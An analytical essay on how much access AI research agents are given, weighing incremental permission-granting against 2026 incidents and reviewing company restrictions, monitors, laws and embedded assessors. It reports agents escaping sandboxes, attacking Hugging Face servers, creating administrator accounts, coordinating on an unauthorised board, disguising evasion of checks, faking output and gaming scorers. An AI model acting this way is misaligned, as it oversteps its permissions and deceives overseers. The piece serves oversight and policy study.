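Engineers usually learn from failures by finding out why a system broke and building the next one better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this method fails for sufficiently capable AI. In his view, people would have to get its goals right on the "first critical try", because a dangerously capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. People can study weaker systems first, since people would survive their failures, but he expects many of the problems to appear only in systems that are already strong enough to be dangerous.

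Yudkowsky's threshold is a level of ability, but for research agents access matters too, because a system with the right permissions needs less ability to do irreparable harm. A model that could never break into a data centre doesn't need to if it already has an operator's permissions. A company could therefore make a system critical, meaning that a serious mistake by it could no longer be corrected, by changing its permissions in an afternoon, without any further training.

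People can correct a mistake if they notice it and can still undo it. The theft of model weights can't be undone. If a successor model is corrupted, the company can go back to a saved copy and train again, however bad the fault, but only if it finds the fault. If it doesn't, the corrupted model starts writing code and tests for the next one, and each generation makes discovery less likely. By this argument, an agent with a contributor's access is more worrying than its permissions suggest, because its worst mistake could stay hidden the longest.

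The reply is that a company can grant this access in steps. It can let a few agents run small experiments, watch them closely, fix what goes wrong and then extend their permissions. Failures at the lower levels are recoverable, and fixing each one improves the safeguards for the next level, so the company never has to depend entirely on an untested system.

The reassurance this gives depends on the number of runs. If the team watches 1,000 runs and sees no serious failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 90 of the 30,000 agents Anthropic counted on one platform could fail seriously. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 30,000, the team would need about 90,000 runs without a serious failure. A large company could collect that many within weeks if the tasks were short, which counts in favour of the reply.

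But the calculation assumes that runs at the next level will resemble the runs already observed, which Yudkowsky denies. An agent in a sealed workspace has no opportunity to alter a main training run, so its good record there is weak evidence of how it would behave with the opportunity. I think this is the main disagreement between the two sides. Collecting more clean runs at the lower level can't settle it. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to two other assumptions in the reply, that people notice failures in time and that an agent has only the access they gave it.

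### An agent that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the best example of the reply working. In the spring, a few people at the company began using a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

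In one test, which is also a public contest, the model had to find ways to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions said to publish them. The model spent about an hour getting out of its restricted environment and published them. In another case, it tried to get other systems' private solutions. When an automatic check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing, but told the user that it was avoiding the check.

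OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One of the misses was a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

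Even in this case, OpenAI could not fully undo the publication. It quickly withdrew the result, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one submitted by another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did no harm because it revealed only a better training recipe, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to take back a secret it wanted to keep.

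### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it concluded that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a hacking test with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. They got out and looked for anything that would help them pass. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

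METR and Redwood Research jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that there were about 1,200 agents, each working in a separate environment. They cooperated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and they spent the following days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts so that the others could learn how the scoring worked.

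Impossible tasks made things worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent had to work, the more likely it was to explore.

OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. Some had planted a substitute for a trusted piece of software in a store that other jobs use, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran it. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster and reached credentials for several of the company's internal services. They also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's systems to the internet. In another run, agents built on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left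 and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began rebuilding the cluster.

These agents were at most experimenters by the definitions used here, with nothing like an operator's permissions, but for a few days some of them had the powers of a system administrator. A company can therefore grant access by degrees and still find that a capable agent has raised its own access by several levels. This supports Yudkowsky's decision to define the threshold by ability.

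The timing also counts against the reply. Agents in training runs had started leaving messages for one another in May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. It fixed that weakness and resumed the hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took four more days to connect it with its own agents.

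Still, people did regain control, although the victim noticed the error before OpenAI did. OpenAI shut the model down, and the report says the incident did not affect the company's customer data or products.

### Mistaken surroundings and small cheats

An agent can also end up with more access than anyone intended without doing anything to get it. In cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. A computer that looked like a target in the exercise could therefore belong to a real company. METR is investigating the incidents, and its agreement covers transcripts from beyond the period in which they occurred.

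Anthropic's automated researchers provide evidence from ordinary research, on a much smaller scale. In Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures, the monitor flagged 2.4% of attempts as cheating. The agents in the earlier project on weak supervisors also found ways to score well without solving the problem, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

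A team that keeps only its best attempt is more exposed to cheating than the detected rate of 2.4% suggests, because a successful cheat tends to score highest. If the monitor catches nine cheats in ten, the true rate is about 2.7%, and about 0.27% of attempts are cheats that nobody caught. Among 150 attempts, the chance of at least one uncaught cheat is about a third. The benchmark that Chen and colleagues held back was a good defence, because a cheat that exploits one benchmark's scoring would usually fail on another.

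### Overreach and sabotage

All of these agents broke rules to finish an assigned task. None of the incidents shows an agent trying to corrupt its successor, copy its own weights to safety or pursue a goal that outlasted the task.

The evidence about the agents' motives is fairly good. METR and Redwood Research read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents tried hard to fool the scorer but rarely seemed to want to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command output, and all of these fakes were obvious trials. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

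One would also expect this pattern from how companies train these models. They reward a model for completing tasks that take hours or days, so it learns to get the reward for its current task. The training does not directly reward a plan that succeeds two model generations later.

Three things weaken the reassurance. First, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how far its systems were compromised. Second, their conclusions about motives depend on the chain of thought. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", because advanced models can manipulate their reasoning text and sometimes complete complex tasks without any. Third, competent sabotage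 would leave few traces, so finding none is limited evidence that none occurred. I would still give the finding a good deal of weight for the models of July 2026, because they wrote openly about cheating and faking records, and a model that does that would probably have been open about sabotage too.

An agent's intent matters more for diagnosing an incident than for assessing the damage. One agent planted substitute software to pass its own test. If another job had run that software, that job would have been corrupted, whatever the agent had intended.

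Training can also pass overreach on to later models without any person or agent planning it. OpenAI found that some of the rule-breaking had earned reward during training, and that agents' attempts to probe their surroundings became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model. The agents that set up the new message board in July came from a model that had trained while the first one was in use.

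### What an advisory role would have prevented

A rule that research agents may only advise would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were being tested and weren't helping with research. It also would not have applied to the agents that first exchanged messages in May, which were in training. A company that sells agents has to let its models practise acting, and it can't measure how well a model hacks without letting it try. To avoid the incident by limiting AI to advice, OpenAI would have had to apply the limit to every model in training and under test, and so stop building agents. Bengio's proposal goes that far, but the advisory role discussed here doesn't.

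Limiting models to an advisory role would have prevented the smaller incidents in which a model was doing research for its user, such as the attempt to get into colleagues' machines. It would also have stopped a model from publishing its own training recipe. The recipe would fit in a paragraph, so a person could have posted it in the right place, but the model would have had to wait for someone to run each trial that led to it.

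If a person had run every attempt for Anthropic's automated researchers, the researchers could not have tampered with the scoring directly. They could still have suggested, in good faith, methods that exploit a weakness in the benchmark. At a cheating rate of 2.4%, the person would have encountered a cheat about once in every 42 attempts and would have had to recognise it.

Limiting agents' access does little to prevent misuse. An insider who wants help with a biological weapon needs only answers, which a helpful-only model would give even at the adviser level. An insider with permission to open the weights can steal them without any AI. Safety filters, staff vetting, and controls on who can use which model protect against misuse, and a company needs them whatever access its agents have.

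Honest errors would get through too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines what could go wrong even if the agents were trying to help. Much AI safety work has no clear score and is hard to supervise, so agents may produce convincing research with a serious flaw that neither they nor the people checking it notice. The company would then believe it had solved a problem that it hadn't. An adviser's report can contain such a flaw as easily as an experimenter's can. Having a person carry out the steps helps only if that person can tell a good result from a bad one.

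The advisory role does give people more time to intervene. The timing model counted the researcher's nights only as a loss, but that delay could have helped in July, when more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message and hundreds joined the attack within hours of the first successful technique. Agents that could act only through a person would have made no progress overnight, and that person would have seen each step and might have asked what it was for. She might not have, though, since the staff on call on 27 June had an alert in front of them and let the test continue.

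## Limits already placed on research agents and what they cost

After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own AI systems. These restrictions give some evidence of what a company loses when it limits access. The evidence is rough because the companies were dealing with emergencies, so they set up no comparison groups and changed several things in the same few weeks. But OpenAI published its chip use before and after one restriction, and Anthropic published how often its monitor blocks an agent.

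### What OpenAI restricted in July and August

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are walled-off software environments where models practise coding during reinforcement learning, so this training can't run without them. OpenAI then restored the service with significant extra restrictions. It reports that the computing it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the restrictions.

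The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, and some stayed on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run did not restart until 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI required staff to run one model, the then-unreleased Astra, only in research environments with higher security. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

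In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed.

They also let us calculate how much of that work was on Astra. If *a* is the Astra-class share before 7 August, Astra-class use fell by 0.592*a* and other use rose by 0.172(1 − *a*). Setting the rise equal to 85% of the fall gives *a* ≈ 0.25. Astra-class work used about a quarter of the chips before the restriction and about a tenth a week later, while total use fell by only about 2%.

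The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the compute "moved rather than stopped". OpenAI expects the same whenever a company introduces new controls, and it wants people debating the pace of AI to consider how companies use the chips that a restriction frees.

### Busy chips and slower progress

The 2% is a poor measure of the loss because the value of chips to research depends on what they run. If an hour of training on another model advances the company half as much as an hour on Astra, the useful work fell by about 14%. If it advances the company a quarter as much, the useful work fell by about 27%. The loss could also have been close to 2%, if lessons from other models carry over to Astra. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would show which estimate is closest, but its teams had presumably ranked the replacement work lower, since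 they weren't already doing it.

The starting period, 20 July to 6 August, was also unusual because most Astra-class experiments, measured by chips, were tests of the new safety and security measures. Some of the later fall may therefore reflect the end of those tests.

Limiting an agent to an advisory role could slow research badly even if the chips stayed busy. A researcher who had to launch every half-hour experiment herself could fill the idle chips with three-day runs queued beforehand. The cluster would look fully used, but by the timing model's figures she would learn from about a quarter as many short rounds.

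The limits also took up staff time, which chip counts don't measure. Researchers lost time rebuilding their workflows in July, and OpenAI moved some existing researchers from other work to safety. In November, OpenAI reported that the working weeks its staff documented on safety and alignment had risen by 77% between January and September, with markedly faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. New hires accounted for part of the increase.

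*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes a much gloomier summary from OpenAI, which said it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" because of the incident. Those costs and delays came from investigating and repairing the damage as well as from the restrictions that followed, and nobody has separated the two.

It is also hard to say whether a permanent limit would slow research more or less than these temporary ones. Planning a limit in advance reduces the slowdown because the company doesn't have to rebuild workflows overnight. But a team that can fill two weeks with work it had been putting off would run out of such work in a year.

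### Why this was no test of an advisory role

OpenAI's summer restrictions applied mainly to models as the subject of research, limiting where the company could train and run them. Restricting models to an advisory role would limit them as researchers, but OpenAI's agents continued to write code and run experiments throughout. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August, the month of the Astra restrictions. Researchers who wanted to use Astra itself as an agent had to do so in a more secure environment, but they didn't have to carry out its actions themselves.

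OpenAI could still get some evidence from the staged return of the container service by comparing the research output of teams that got it back early with that of teams that got it back later. This would measure research rather than chip use, but the comparison would be imperfect because the riskiest work probably resumed last and may also be the most productive.

### The September pause

On 20 September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models because a research model had exploited a mistake in the company's set-up and got partial access to the internet. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Of the restrictions so far, this came closest to an advisory role, because without tools OpenAI's strongest models could at most answer questions from its staff. Weaker models could presumably still act as agents,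 which would have reduced the effect of the pause.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the leading models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI has not reported how much its researchers got done during the pause, but it has reported that the median researcher's use of agents rose from about $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October, at list prices.

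That 62% rise could be partly a rebound from the pause. If the September figure is a plain daily average and researchers used no agents from 20 to 30 September, then they used about $2,400 a day in the first 19 days, the same as in October. They almost certainly did not stop entirely, so the underlying growth was somewhere between zero and 62%. Even with the pause, September's figure was about two and a half times the $600 of mid-August. Daily figures would show how far use fell on 20 September and how far it recovered with weaker models before the pause ended.

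After the pause, OpenAI resumed training its leading models, now without access to the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an offline environment where models practise browsing on stored copies of web pages, behind several layers of containers, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI says this is the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

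The five access levels don't include this kind of limit, because an agent can still be an experimenter without an internet connection. The limit blocks the usual routes for stealing weights or attacking other companies, while letting the agent run trials at full speed. The agent would lose access to new papers and software that nobody has copied in, but this is a small loss compared with waiting overnight for each launch. If other research agents can work the same way, a company can get a good deal of protection with little loss of speed.

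How much protection a sandbox provides depends on whether the agents can break out. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from sandboxes, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that take more effort.

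On 22 October, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

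### Checking actions instead of forbidding them

Anthropic also said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It didn't publish how much this slowed its work, and measures of its overall progress are too coarse to show the effect. If the pause halved progress for three weeks, the company would lose about 3% of a year's gains, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the speed-up.

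For everyday research, Anthropic relies on an automated monitor that checks every agent action on its main internal platform before it is carried out. The monitor blocks about 1 in 47,000 actions.

If each of the roughly 30,000 agents took one action a minute (an assumption for illustration), together they would take about 43 million actions a day, and the monitor would block about 920 of them. An agent running continuously would be blocked about once a month. Reviewing each block for fifteen minutes would take 29 people, while approving every action at ten seconds each would take 15,000.

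Each check also adds a delay. At two seconds per check, an agent that acts once a minute would work about 3% more slowly. By comparison, requiring a person to launch half-hour experiments makes research more than four times slower in the timing model. The monitor also needs chips. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reports that about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety. If Anthropic counted the monitor under safety, the monitor used at most that share.

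So checking agents' actions appears to slow a company far less than forbidding them. But the block rate doesn't show how well the checks work. If all the blocks are correct and the monitor catches nine bad actions in ten, about 100 bad actions a day get through in this example. If it catches half, about 920 do. The published rate would be 1 in 47,000 either way. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is easy to fool.

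The claim to check *every* action also depends on the system recognising which activity comes from agents. In a pilot assessment of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, METR found a flaw that could cause the system to misclassify agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw highly non-obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

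Removing a permission limits an agent without relying on a monitor's judgement. A company can also combine removal with monitoring, by withholding the few permissions that research rarely needs and monitoring everything else the agent does.

### What researchers would trade for their agents

In the November update, OpenAI reported a survey that asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, 101 members of the research staff took part.

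The formula for compute and labour converts these answers into lost output. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 2, losing 30% of compute lowers a team's output by 16–18%, and losing 40% of its people lowers it by 21–25%. With a weight of one-third on labour and an elasticity of 1, the losses are about 21% and 16% respectively. On these answers, the agents are worth roughly a sixth to a quarter of a team's output.

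This is much less than Anthropic's poll suggested, in which staff estimated their output at four times what it would be without AI. The questions differ, and the gap could have several causes. Three months is short, and a team that gave up its agents might postpone the work agents do best. Staff may also have been reluctant to trade away colleagues. People are also bad at judging how AI tools affect their own speed.

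The answers are most useful for the dispute over access if respondents imagined replacing their agents with a strong chat assistant. They would then have been estimating almost exactly what is lost when an agent can only advise and not act. If they imagined working without AI, their answers overstate that loss, because they would still have the agent's advice. A repeat of the survey could settle this by telling respondents which alternative to imagine.

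OpenAI's breakdown by task gives some support to the view that agents limited to advice keep much of their value. Agents working alone succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, and the Russian report gives 72% for answering technical questions. An agent with read-only access can do both jobs. Agents working alone succeeded in only 35% of attempts to launch training runs, 29% of attempts to build environments for training and evaluation, and 25% of attempts to write code for serving models. The last two jobs mostly involve writing code, which an agent limited to advice can also do, though it can't test the code.

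Success rates don't directly measure value, however. A launch that fails in two minutes wastes little time, and an agent that can see the error may succeed on the next try. OpenAI also warns that the rates depend on which tasks its staff choose to hand over, and staff probably hand over harder tasks as the models improve.

### What company policies require

Companies impose most of the existing limits on themselves, through policies that promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given capability. Several of these policies cover AI research. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had promised to add new security protections before releasing a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or would speed up AI development too much.

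OpenAI's "research intern" of September 2026 comes fairly close to the first of these descriptions, although people still intervene in many of its longer tasks. Anthropic has since replaced that version of its policy, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor. Delaney and colleagues note that the new version has a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which depends on a model's position in the company as well as its ability. The company analysis that co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November will also cover how well Anthropic is meeting the policy, according to the statement ETV Bharat reproduced.

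None of these thresholds requires a company to keep its agents at a particular level of access. Each requires safeguards that are good enough for a model of a certain ability, and the company can meet it by securing the weights, adding monitors or withholding permissions. The effect on research can be indirect. In Astra's case, a cybersecurity threshold changed where OpenAI's researchers could run the model.

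### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally and from a model that gets around oversight. Before using a model extensively inside the company, they must review whether their protections are adequate. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

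New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to WXXI News, has largely identical text. Both laws require a company to follow its plan, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither sets a minimum standard for the plan's contents. A company could give every research agent an operator's access, explain how it manages the risk, and still comply. But if its plan reserves main training runs for people, letting an agent start one would break the law. The laws can make a voluntary limit binding, presumably until the company rewrites its plan.

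The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, though it applies only to companies that sign it. Other developers must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it is unclear how far the Act covers internal use. Signatories must treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. They must justify accepting the risks that remain, and describe to the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or test other models. They must also protect against theft and sabotage by the models themselves. A company could hardly do that without controlling what its agents can reach, but the code lets each company choose its controls.

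Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its section on safety plans.

| Rule | What it requires for internal use | Does it limit agents' permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds | Stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set capability | Only if the company chooses that safeguard |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A published plan that the company must follow; regular risk reports | Only if the plan does |
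| EU code of practice | Assessment of research automation as a risk; protection against sabotage and escape by models | Indirectly, by requiring protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published plan and a yearly independent audit | Only if the plan does |

Delaney and colleagues, who wrote a guide to the reports, don't propose a limit on permissions either. They want companies to disclose what their internal agents can do and who watches them, and to argue that any added risk is acceptable. If an incident or a new permission seriously undermines that argument, they would give the company 14 days to replace it. They also expect arguments based on restricting a model's opportunities to become less reliable as models improve, so companies would have to rely more on evidence about a model's motives.

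### Assessors inside the company

A company's reports are only as reliable as the company that writes them, so embedded assessment places independent evaluators inside the company. They have access similar to an employee's and can inspect live systems and question staff. Bank regulators already send in inspectors on similar terms. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors at AI companies continuously examine the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment, with public reports at least every quarter.

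The first trials were small. In the pilot at Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring system. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research worked on site for six days after the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

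The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to hosting embedded assessors. McCandlish has said that METR's later review of Anthropic's pace of development began well before that commitment and is separate from it. Under the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, assessors could take an unresolved concern to the company's board and, in serious cases, eventually to a government body, but they could not order the company to withdraw an agent's permissions.

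Assessors could tell the public whether a limit exists. Permissions are easier to inspect than monitors, because an assessor can look up whether any agent account may start a main training run but has to estimate how many bad actions a monitor misses. The assessor would also have to try to break the limit, because the agents that took control of an OpenAI cluster in July used administrator accounts they had created themselves.
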